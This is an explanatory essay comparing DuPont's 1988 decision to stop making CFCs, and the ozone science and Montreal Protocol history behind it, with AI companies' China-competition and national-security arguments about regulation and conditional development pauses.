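# DuPont's 1988 decision to stop making CFCs and AI companies' national-security arguments since 2023

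## The two cases and the terms needed to compare them

On 24 March 1988 DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making them. CFCs cooled most of the world's refrigerators, and they destroy the ozone layer. Nine days before the announcement, a scientific body called the Ozone Trends Panel had reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Three weeks before the announcement, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont's chairman had turned down three US senators who asked the company to stop making CFCs. DuPont did not commit to a timetable. In the Los Angeles Times article *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*, a DuPont spokeswoman said the company expected to phase out most CFCs by the end of the century if it could develop nontoxic substitutes and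 a commercial process for making them.

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent the White House its proposals for a national plan on artificial intelligence. OpenAI (2025) objected to the AI laws that American states were drafting, citing 781 bills from the first weeks of that year alone. It argued that these laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, because officials can enforce them more easily against American companies, and it asked the government to neutralize this "potential PRC benefit" (the PRC is the People's Republic of China). It wanted the federal government to override state rules on the security of advanced models, which lawyers call preemption, and to offer companies a "purely voluntary" partnership instead.

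DuPont gave up a product, while AI companies asked for relief from rules. But DuPont had also made arguments about foreign competition, and by 2026 several AI companies were asking for limits on themselves. The question is when an industry's argument about foreign competitors leads to limits and when it prevents them.

### CFCs, the ozone layer and DuPont

Researchers at General Motors discovered the first CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. They were cheap and, unlike other early refrigerants, nontoxic. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how their use spread from refrigeration to spray cans, cleaning metal parts in electronics and blowing insulating foam. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that by 1988 the market was worth $2.7 billion a year, and that all 8.2 million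 refrigerators and freezers American factories made in 1987 contained CFCs.

What made CFCs safe in a kitchen made them dangerous higher up. They react with almost nothing, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 9 to 30 miles above the ground, where ozone absorbs nearly all of the sun's damaging ultraviolet light. There, strong sunlight splits chlorine atoms off the CFC molecule. A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule:

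Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The chlorine monoxide (ClO) then meets one of the loose oxygen atoms that sunlight produces at that height, and gives its own oxygen up:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom acts as a catalyst, coming out unchanged and starting again. Over Antarctica in spring, where loose oxygen atoms are scarce, a related cycle destroys the ozone. A chlorine atom stops destroying ozone only when another reaction locks it into a more stable compound. Small quantities of chlorine matter because each atom destroys so many ozone molecules. The Los Angeles Times, in *Depletion Greater Than Thought*, put the number in the millions, but the usual textbook figure is nearer 100,000.

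According to the newspaper, CFCs take 15 to 30 years to reach the stratosphere, so the damage continues long after production stops. They also mix through the whole atmosphere, so a can sprayed in Delaware does the same harm as one sprayed in Lyon. A country that limits its own CFCs therefore protects the ozone layer only in proportion to its share of the world's emissions. Opponents of a national limit could correctly say that it would not solve the problem by itself.

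In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its main foreign rivals were European, including Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required its members to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it in steps to half of the 1986 level by 1998, according to *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). When DuPont made its announcement in 1988, the treaty had not yet come into force, and it required only half the cut that the company was promising. Members agreed in London in 1990 to end all production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to the start of 1996.

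The replacements fall into two families, HCFCs and HFCs. HCFCs contain some chlorine, but most of it never reaches the stratosphere because the molecules break down lower in the air. HFCs contain no chlorine, but they warm the climate. The usual summary of 1988, that DuPont agreed to limits once such substitutes were in view, is disputed. Two days after the announcement, company officials were saying that alternatives for key uses were at least five years off.

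### The AI companies and their rivals

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions across most subjects. The most relevant American firms are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London but American-owned), Meta and xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, whose R1 model OpenAI cited in its 2025 proposals as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, which makes it hard for any government to control its spread.

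The AI case differs from the CFC case in two important ways. First, scientists had measured the loss of ozone by 1988, whereas people who study AI disagree about how large its dangers are and how to measure them. Second, DuPont feared losing sales to firms in countries allied with the United States, while OpenAI was writing about a state that Washington treats as an adversary. An AI company can therefore claim that a limit would harm national security as well as lose the company its market, a claim DuPont could not make about refrigerants.

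"Restraint" here means any limit on making, training, releasing or selling a technology, whether a firm chooses it or a law or treaty requires it. DuPont's phase-out and the Montreal Protocol were both restraints, and so is a state law that requires an AI company to test a model before release.

### Framing, securitization and regulatory capture

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to emphasize so that one conclusion seems natural. The same safety bill can be presented as consumer protection or as help for a foreign power. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a critical opinion article, reports that the American Edge Project, a group Meta funded, paid for advertisements that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

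Securitization is a stronger move of the same sort. The term comes from the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. On their account, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the state, and claims that the threat justifies taking unusual measures and putting off ordinary political debate. The issue is securitized only if an audience accepts the claim. Until then, the speaker has made only an attempt, which they call a "securitizing move".

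Copyright is a plain example. Courts and legislators ordinarily decide whether an AI company may train its models on other people's books, weighing the interests of authors against those of users. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that the question was also "a matter of national security", and that if Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument makes an author's demand for payment appear to be an obstacle to the country's defence. By the strict definition it was only a move, since OpenAI asked the government to preserve an existing legal doctrine, fair use, and did not ask for emergency powers.

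Calling a claim securitizing describes how it works on an audience and leaves open whether it is true. A threat can be both real and convenient for those who invoke it. Judging whether the AI companies' claims are true requires evidence on how far China trails and what a given rule would cost.

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the firms it regulates. The textbook example is a rule so expensive to follow that only large firms can afford it. AI companies that ask for regulation are regularly accused of regulatory capture. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for a conditional worldwide slowdown, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused it of wanting the government to protect its position against cheaper open-source models, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In November, *AI safety legislation has a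 conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the big American labs were warning of danger just as cheap Chinese open-weight models cut into their commercial edge.

The definition is broader than these critics usually assume, because a weak rule can also serve firms. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have protected companies from liability and state law if they joined its voluntary scheme. A rule that benefits a firm is also not necessarily bad. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont stood to profit from the Montreal Protocol, but the Protocol still reduced CFC production.

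### One argument, four demands

The foreign-competitor argument has the same skeleton in both industries:

1. We accept a limit on what we make or sell.
2. Our rival abroad does not accept it.
3. The rival gains the customers, or the power, that we give up.
4. So the limit harms us.

American CFC makers had been through this sequence. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but European firms kept selling CFCs for that use. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. In the AI version, which can be called the China argument, the rival is China and step 3 is a loss of national security.

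Competition from domestic rivals raises a similar worry. Fortune (2026) cited experts who said that no AI company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious competitors would pull ahead. A national law can deal with that problem because it binds every company in the country on the same day. It does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, so the foreign version of the argument is harder to answer.

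Even if all four steps hold, they show only that the limit does harm, and they leave out its purpose. To get from "this harms us" to "do not do this", a speaker must also claim that the loss to the rival outweighs the danger the limit would reduce. Speakers often leave this premise unstated. Without it, the argument is compatible with several different requests, four of which recur.

The most familiar is to have no limit, so that step 1 never happens. OpenAI's complaint about state laws is nearly a pure example of this. It offered a voluntary alternative, so a company that disliked the terms could stay out.

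A company can instead ask for the same limit for everyone, which addresses step 2. In September 1986, eighteen months before announcing that it would stop making CFCs, DuPont said in a statement on CFCs that trade and economic equity were at stake and that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". Because it feared being undercut, DuPont concluded that the United Nations should adopt a worldwide limit on emissions, though the same fear might have led it to resist any rule.

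Measures against the rival target step 3. The speaker tries to stop the competitor from gaining and need not accept any restraint on its own products. In AI, the main measure of this kind is export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad. In its 2025 proposals, OpenAI asked the US government to keep strict controls on advanced chips for China and to consider widening them.

The last demand is for a limit that starts only when the rival accepts it. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal took this form. According to Fudan University's analysis, leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with some means of verifying that they had. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so", as Transformer reported in *AI CEOs want to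 slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the standard model of such situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would rather stop together than race together, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. If that is accurate, a side risks very little by promising to stop once the other does. The promise may be sincere, but making it isn't enough to show that.

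A conditional limit is easy to confuse with a request for a common limit, but they differ in who has to act. A company that asks for a common limit has to work for one, and outsiders can check whether it lobbies for the treaty or quietly against it. If a company says it will stop when China stops, it leaves the decision to China. Conditions also vary in how much control they give to others. The Montreal Protocol would take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world CFC consumption, had ratified it. In August 1988 the United States, Mexico and several smaller countries had ratified it, which was not enough, the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. But no small producer could block the treaty by staying out, as it could have if every country had been required to ratify.

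These categories fit statements better than they fit companies. OpenAI, for example, asked for relief from state laws and for controls on China in the same document. DuPont's March 1988 announcement fits none of the four categories exactly. The company committed before its European rivals did, so its promise did not depend on them, though it did depend on finding substitutes. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division and had also signed the 1986 statement, presented the decision in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* as support for the Montreal Protocol and urged all nations to ratify it faster.

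## From resistance to phase-out: DuPont and CFCs, 1974 to March 1988

In 1972, two years before anyone claimed that CFCs destroyed ozone, DuPont invited the world's other manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, the chemical family that includes CFCs. DuPont wrote in the invitation that users were releasing close to a billion pounds a year and that it would be prudent to find out what the chemicals did to plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research programme that eventually spent at least $20 million, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the phase-out.

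By 1974, James Lovelock, a British scientist, had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. That year, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that the gases would reach the stratosphere, where their chlorine would destroy ozone. They then held a press conference with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, and warned that losing even 10% of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They wanted consumers to boycott hairsprays, deodorants and insecticides that used CFCs, and governments to ban them.

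These were all predictions. Nobody had measured a loss of ozone, and DuPont based its case on the lack of such measurements for most of the next 14 years.

### A promise with a condition, 1975

Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont and other chemical companies put some $3 million to $5 million into university research, and that DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. In a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont said that if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons caused a "health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer", it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The wording comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile case study that accuses the company of a strategy of denial and delay.

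DuPont did not say whether a computer model's forecast of ozone loss would be enough evidence or whether the loss had to be measured. In practice, the company held out for a measurement. In 1979 it was still arguing that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected", which was true as far as anyone then knew. But CFCs act so slowly that by the time a loss could be measured, those already in the air would cause further loss for years.

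In another respect the promise was generous, because its terms did not depend on what competitors did. DuPont would have had to stop making CFCs even if Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain went on selling them.

The company also warned about the cost of acting too soon. In 1975, a DuPont spokesman estimated that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. A ban would have eliminated all of that output and employment only if nobody could make refrigerators or spray deodorant without CFCs, and deodorant makers soon showed that they could.

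Foreign producers were hardly part of the argument at this stage. No government had yet restricted CFCs, so a foreign rival profiting from American restraint was at most hypothetical. DuPont wanted no limit, or at least none yet, and argued that the science was doubtful and that American jobs were at stake.

### Spray cans, 1975 to 1980

A federal task force recommended in 1975 that the government restrict CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. Legislators in a dozen states introduced bills. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required companies to label them.

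Customers moved even faster. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs as a propellant. Gillette and others followed and advertised against brands that had not switched. As much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business was at risk, by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, and the change came too fast for the company to bring its own less damaging propellant to market. Three federal agencies banned all nonessential CFC sprays in 1978. By then, Andersen and colleagues write, almost every American company had given them up.

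Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands passed bans too. The rest of Europe did not, and ICI and the French company Atochem kept selling CFCs for sprays. European spray makers said they had no alternative to CFCs, although the cans they shipped to the United States after its ban contained none.

Maxwell and Briscoe put a number on the foreign-competitor argument, estimating that acting alone cost American producers 20% of the world market. That estimate needs some care, because the American share seems to have fallen mostly because American demand collapsed while European demand held up, which would lower it even if no customer changed supplier. CFCs were cheap but costly to ship, so manufacturers built their plants near their customers, and a European firm could not easily have taken over an American one's buyers. Much of the collapse also came before the aerosol ban, because consumers and consumer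 brands had turned against the sprays. DuPont would still have lost a good part of that business if Washington had done nothing.

DuPont did suffer damage, whatever the cause. American factories could now make far more CFCs than customers wanted, and for more than a decade producers could not raise their prices in real terms. Managers had also watched the US government act on what they regarded as a scare while European governments left rival producers alone. The grievance lasted after CFC spray cans were gone, and over the next ten years people in industry and government drew two quite different conclusions from it.

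### The Alliance and the quiet years, 1980 to 1985

By 1980 the Academy had estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. That year the EPA formally found that CFCs leaking from refrigerators, air conditioners and other products endangered the public. It proposed extending the limits on sprays to those products and, in time, banning CFCs altogether.

DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of CFC producers and their customers. Only a handful of American firms made CFCs, but many used them. David Doniger, an NRDC lawyer who has worked on the issue since the late 1970s, recalls in the group's *Clean Air Warrior* that the Alliance tried to scare everyone whose job depended on air conditioning or aerosols.

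It had little to do. Most people thought that the end of CFC sprays had solved the problem, and the newspapers had turned to other subjects. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, did not want new environmental rules. In reports in 1982 and 1983, the Academy cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, after chemists had remeasured some of the reactions used in the models.

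The fall in the forecasts from 16% to 2–4% in about three years gave DuPont good reason to distrust the next alarming one. But the forecasts assumed that the world would go on releasing CFCs at a steady rate, a limitation that became important later.

DuPont stopped paying for research on replacements. Its chemists had identified several by the end of the 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs while CFCs stayed legal. In these years the company still opposed any limit beyond the spray ban, and it got its way without much argument. American producers could now also complain that they had already sacrificed once while Europe had not, though they barely needed to.

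The EPA's 1980 finding still stood, however. The Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, requires the agency to act on such a finding. The agency did not, so NRDC sued. In the settlement, the EPA accepted a deadline for deciding whether the United States needed further rules on CFCs. Doniger remembers the deadline as 1986. In early 1987 Senator Max Baucus understood it to be that May, according to his written questions in *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)* (1987), a folder of White House papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

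### From no American rule to one rule for everyone, 1985 to 1987

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring since at least 1981. The loss reached about 40% over an area the size of the United States. No model had predicted it, and nobody could yet prove the cause. Two years later the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* quoted Rowland as saying, "The hole changed everything. It got the governments to believe there is a problem."

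Sales of CFCs for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown enough to offset falling sales for sprays, and DuPont expected growth of several per cent a year to continue indefinitely. In June 1986 DuPont's Joe Steed, a chemical physicist who managed environmental questions for the Freon division, and Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, reran the models with growing instead of steady production. They used assumptions close to those of a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report. Ozone fell significantly in almost every scenario they tested.

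They concluded that the industry should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. The EPA was saying publicly that the world needed an immediate cut of 85%. Both positions could be consistent with the same chemistry, because DuPont was proposing to stop the growth in emissions, while the EPA was talking about stopping the growth in atmospheric chlorine. CFCs break down so slowly that the atmosphere was destroying only about 15% as much each year as people were releasing. If emissions stayed flat, the amount in the air would keep growing. To stop that growth, emissions had to fall by about 85%.

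Steed had also talked to Kevin Fay, who ran the Alliance. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, both believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent them.

The company then reversed its public position. September 1986 is a better date for the change than August, which some accounts give. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its own change before making its policy public in September. The editor of *Environmental Conservation*, which printed the company's statement that winter, noted that it had arrived with a circular letter dated 26 September. The August date may reflect the company's internal decision, which came some time after the June modelling.

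In that statement DuPont argued that measurements over 20 years showed no persistent change in global ozone and that the models predicted no significant change for at least several decades. But it said all of the models now predicted serious losses if emissions rose to three to five times their current level, and that scientists might need decades to determine how much growth was safe. DuPont therefore called it "prudent" to limit emissions worldwide in the meantime.

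Besides a worldwide limit under the United Nations, DuPont wanted the EPA to negotiate with producers, users and environmental groups, so that any further American regulation would be "consistent with international agreements". A treaty would bind the Europeans too, an obvious attraction for a firm that had been through the American ban on CFC spray cans. If American rules had to match the treaty, Washington also could not go further on its own.

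After 1978, the fear that Europeans would profit had been a reason to oppose further American rules. Steed and Fay now expected new rules, either for American producers alone or for everyone, and given that choice, the same fear was a reason to ask for a treaty.

Reagan's officials reasoned in the same way. On 18 May 1987 a White House working group briefed the cabinet's Domestic Policy Council on the ozone talks. The briefing is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987). The officials were worried about the Clean Air Act, which they said set a low threshold for action compared with other environmental laws. A court order already required the EPA to publish a proposed decision by 1 December. They said American rules alone would not protect the ozone layer, and that one important aim of an early treaty was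 to "avoid disadvantages to U.S. industry resulting from unilateral U.S. action". Doniger, who was on the other side of the lawsuit, also says the administration knew that without a treaty American companies would be the only ones under a ban.

The threat was credible because the EPA had not ruled out acting on it. In a draft of his Senate testimony that May, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *330* (1987), the agency's head, Lee Thomas, planned to say that the EPA preferred a treaty, but that if the talks failed it would consider acting alone or with like-minded countries, and would choose the measures that put the most pressure on others to follow. The EPA was also careful not to act too early. It had joined NRDC in asking the court for more time, partly because an American proposal during the talks might have unsettled them.

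Other officials saw the American ban on CFC spray cans as a reason to hold back. In March 1987 the Commerce Department drew up questions for the Council, which are in the same Ronald Reagan Presidential Library papers as Baucus's. Commerce staff wrote that the United States, having banned sprays years earlier, had "little prospect of inducing countries to join a protocol". They argued that the ban had not reduced CFC emissions, and that acting alone again "would be no more successful" and might seriously hurt American industry. They also asked whether the EPA would roll its rules back if the treaty turned out weaker. The staff were using the foreign-competitor argument in its older form, against an American limit, and they doubted whether a common limit was possible.

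The Commerce Department's history was wrong about CFC production after the spray rules. By DuPont's own account, world production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. It returned to that level only by the mid-1980s, as other uses grew to replace sprays. The restrictions that a few countries adopted did not solve the problem, but together with the consumer boycott they appear to have kept production below its peak for most of a decade.

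By then the cost argument had also weakened. The president's Council of Economic Advisers reported in May 1987 that industry expected a freeze to cost about $1 billion in total up to the year 2000. The 1975 figure of $8 billion a year measured something different, and a freeze is much milder than a ban, but the gap suggests that the old figure had little to do with the cost of regulation. The Council estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. The benefits were about 100 times the highest official estimate of the costs. The economists assumed that people would not respond to stronger sunlight by covering up, so the number of deaths is probably too high, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if it were much too high.

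The industry and governments still disagreed about how strict the common rule should be. A company can sincerely want one rule for all producers and still want it to be weak, as nearly everyone in the industry did. From November 1986, the United States officially supported a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. European producers accepted a limit only if it left room for some growth. They also suspected that DuPont had changed its mind because it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, so each side feared its foreign competitors. American foam makers, whose products used 30% of the country's CFCs, supported a global cap on production. A Dow Chemical executive repeated that support at a press conference in April 1987, according to a trade-magazine report in McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), a transcript of a libel trial in London.

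DuPont's position fell between those of the EPA and the Europeans. It wanted a worldwide limit but said that the science did not yet justify reductions. If the industry had to move to other chemicals, DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years for the change, while the EPA and the environmental groups wanted ten. In 1987 it told Congress that "there is no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". DuPont was by then on record in favour of regulation, but it opposed an American rule stricter than everyone else's.

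Early in 1987 Robert Stafford, a Republican senator from Vermont, asked administration witnesses whether the industry was honouring the 1975 pledge, and whether DuPont and its competitor Allied supported a worldwide ban. He thought few people could still credibly deny that ozone loss had been "measured, and confirmed". He was right about Antarctica, but DuPont was talking about the global average, for which nobody had yet published a convincing measurement. The company would not treat the Antarctic hole as proof until someone had shown what caused it.

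A round of negotiations in Vienna ended on 27 February 1987 with almost no progress. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, blamed European governments and chemical companies for concentrating on "short-term profits" and called a cut of 20% "simply ridiculous". West Germany was ready to seek 50%, while Britain was the most reluctant. On 16 September, governments meeting in Montreal adopted a 50% cut as a compromise. Developing countries got a ten-year exemption, and industrial countries could make extra CFCs to export to them. Doniger estimated that the real cut was about 35%.

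DuPont supported the treaty but objected to the cuts it required. On the day governments adopted it, company spokeswoman Cathy Forte told the Los Angeles Times that the cuts were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". The company had asked for a common limit and got a stricter one than it wanted, but it preferred that to an American rule that might be stricter still. Its support also depended on assurances from American officials that European producers could not gain an advantage from the treaty's terms, which restricted trade with countries that did not join.

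In December the EPA proposed American rules to carry out the treaty, and they followed it closely. Thomas had once called for a 95% cut, but he now said new research had convinced him that 50% would maintain ozone at its existing level. "I'm glad they stuck closely to the international accord," Fay said in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Since September 1986 the Alliance had been asking that its members face no tougher limits than their European competitors, and for the time being it had that. The lawsuit had not produced a separate American rule.

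### Three weeks in March 1988

The compromise lasted only a few months. Research flights into the Antarctic hole, which began before the signing, detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. This made it hard to argue that the hole was a natural event. In November 1987 members of Congress called for new negotiations to strengthen the treaty, and in February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs.

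Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, refused on 4 March in a letter to the senators. *Du Pont* reprints its main passage. Heckert wrote that the company stood by its 1975 commitment and would stop making "fully halogenated" CFCs if they threatened health. (In a fully halogenated CFC, chlorine and fluorine atoms have replaced all the hydrogen, so the molecule lasts long enough to reach the stratosphere.) But for the moment, he wrote, "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He added that there was no measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone.

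This was a barely defensible description of the global figures. Ozone rises and falls naturally with the seasons, the winds and the eleven-year solar cycle, and nobody had yet published a careful separation of those swings from a long-term loss. It was a much weaker answer on Antarctica. Heckert did not mention foreign competitors in the passage. He refused to go beyond the treaty and gave the reason DuPont had given since 1975, that the danger was not proven.

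On 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by as much as 6% in winter. The panel had reanalysed ground-station records and allowed for natural cycles. The losses were larger than the models had predicted, and the panel could not say how large they would become.

These losses, though small in percentage terms, undermined DuPont's stated position. In 1986 it had justified a cap without cuts on the grounds that global ozone was stable and would remain so for decades at current emissions. Ozone was already declining, and a model that had missed this decline was unlikely to forecast the coming decades well. The critics' old objection to waiting also fully applied, because Rowland had calculated that depletion would get worse for another 20 years even if every factory closed immediately.

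McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. It is unclear how much Heckert knew on 4 March of what the panel was about to report. As soon as the report came out, McFarland and Steed recommended to Joseph Glas, the head of the Freon division, that the company curtail production. They concluded that the world would have to all but eliminate CFCs to restore the stratosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe write that senior management accepted the recommendation and announced the phase-out in "less than a week". The panel reported on 15 March and DuPont made its announcement on 24 March, nine days later. "Less than a week" may refer only to the time that senior managers took.

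The commitment DuPont announced on 24 March 1988 was narrower on paper than the headlines suggested. It covered the fully halogenated CFCs and left out CFC-22, the gas in most home air conditioners, which contains some hydrogen and does much less harm to ozone. DuPont promised an "orderly transition" as substitutes became available, and its end-of-century date was a target it could miss if the replacements failed their safety tests. One of them, a solvent for the electronics industry, had just failed. "There aren't any guarantees," Steed told the Los Angeles Times about the leading candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators.

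Even with those conditions, it was a large step for a company whose chairman had just told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions.

DuPont had moved before its competitors, but it kept asking for a common limit. Glas called on governments to begin the treaty's scientific review at once so that they could consider deeper cuts. DuPont had a practical reason to want them. If the treaty stayed at a 50% cut, a refrigerator maker unwilling to pay the price of a new chemical could keep buying CFCs from ICI, Atochem or DuPont's American rival Allied-Signal past the end of the century.

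The announcement alarmed DuPont's allies more than its rivals. The companies that used CFCs had lobbied beside it in the Alliance for eight years. They owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs to run, and they now wanted to know who would supply the chemicals.

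## Why DuPont changed course, and what it did next, 1988 to 1996

DuPont could not yet tell those customers what they would buy instead, since it estimated that the key alternatives were at least five years away. People have offered five reasons why it promised to stop selling CFCs before it had replacements: new science, higher profits on the replacements, fear of American rules, a wish for European producers to face the same limits, and credit for going first. More than one can be true, but they imply different times for DuPont to act. It acted twice. In September 1986 it backed a worldwide cap, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

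### The science

DuPont said it acted because of the science. Dwight Bedsole, speaking for the company, told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect during the week they made it. Heckert, the chairman, later recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act". Glas, the head of the Freon division, told the New York Times that his children had called the news fantastic and that the decision "felt good". Abbotts (1990) repeats this remark in *Making of the Ozone Hole*, with some scepticism about the rest of the industry.

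The dates mostly support them. On 4 March Heckert refused to go further because the evidence was missing, on 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel supplied it, and on 24 March DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. Little else seems to have changed in those 20 days.

It also mattered who brought the findings to DuPont. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and what to do about it. Here, these were atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries, who passed findings to governments and CFC makers and helped both write their policies. McFarland, DuPont's scientist on the panel, fits this description well. DuPont's managers therefore heard the case for a phase-out from their own staff, and did not have to decide whether to trust an environmental group that had sued the government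 over CFCs.

But every other producer could read the same report. Falkner points out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the panel's findings did not dictate any particular policy, and that DuPont could have kept calling the treaty a reasonable compromise, as most companies that used CFCs did. Hoechst, the largest German producer, did not support an eventual phase-out until December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. DuPont itself had not changed course when scientists found chemical traces of CFCs at work in the Antarctic ozone hole in the autumn of 1987, and Heckert was still refusing to stop production the following March.

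Bedsole's testimony may be accurate but prove little. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, argue that management had settled the commercial question in 1986, when it decided that the company's future was in substitutes. If so, management didn't need to reopen the question during a hurried week in March.

### The money

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont gave up a poor business. Prices were stagnant, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts. The replacements would be hard to make, so only a handful of big firms could produce them, and each planned to specialise in particular compounds. Buyers would not resist higher prices much, because refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. The only obstacle was that buyers had no reason to switch to a more expensive chemical while CFCs remained on sale, and only governments could give them one.

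They report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two most common CFCs, and that it planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. Revenue is price times volume, so relative to the old business:

new revenue ÷ old revenue = price multiple × share of the old volume

If DuPont sold 40% of its former volume at 5 times the old price, it would take in twice as much money. At 10 times the price, it would take in four times as much.

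Estimates of revenue from the new chemicals depend heavily on the inputs. An international team of experts assembled by the EPA in 1987 estimated that the chemicals would cost only 3 to 5 times as much as CFCs to produce, according to Andersen and colleagues. If competition had pushed prices down to that level, revenue at 40% of the old volume would have been 1.2 to 2 times the old figure. At that volume, revenue would have matched the old figure if the new chemicals sold for 2.5 times the price of CFCs.

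Higher revenue also did not guarantee higher profit, because the replacements cost more to make. Suppose DuPont used to sell 100 kilograms of CFCs at $1.50, within the price range of the time, for $150. It now sells 40 kilograms of a substitute at $7.50 to $15, for $300 to $600. If the substitute costs 3 to 5 times the old price to produce, making 40 kilograms costs $180 to $300. That leaves between nothing and $420. DuPont still had to pay for research, safety tests and new plants out of this margin, and Maxwell and Briscoe put the investment in the hundreds of millions of dollars for each substitute. It also had to write off equipment for making CFCs, and a regulator might ban the new chemical before the plant had paid for itself.

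DuPont did have a profit motive, but it was taking a gamble, and a fairly small one for the company as a whole. Falkner notes that CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987. Even if CFC revenue had quadrupled, it would have made up less than 8% of the total. This small share made CFCs cheap to give up, but it also meant that DuPont stood to gain only modestly from replacing them.

DuPont did not seem to be in a hurry to profit from CFC substitutes. It objected to the 50% cut in 1987 and wanted 20 to 30 years for any changeover. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company needed time to develop substitutes, and that a cap was enough at first because customers in growing markets would not keep using a chemical that might run short. That explains DuPont's support for a cap in 1986 quite well, but not why Heckert turned down the senators' request on 4 March 1988 and his company accepted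 it 20 days later.

The basic CFC patents had expired decades before DuPont's 1988 decision, contrary to the popular claim that DuPont's patents were about to run out. General Motors had patented the CFC family around 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry played no part in the decision.

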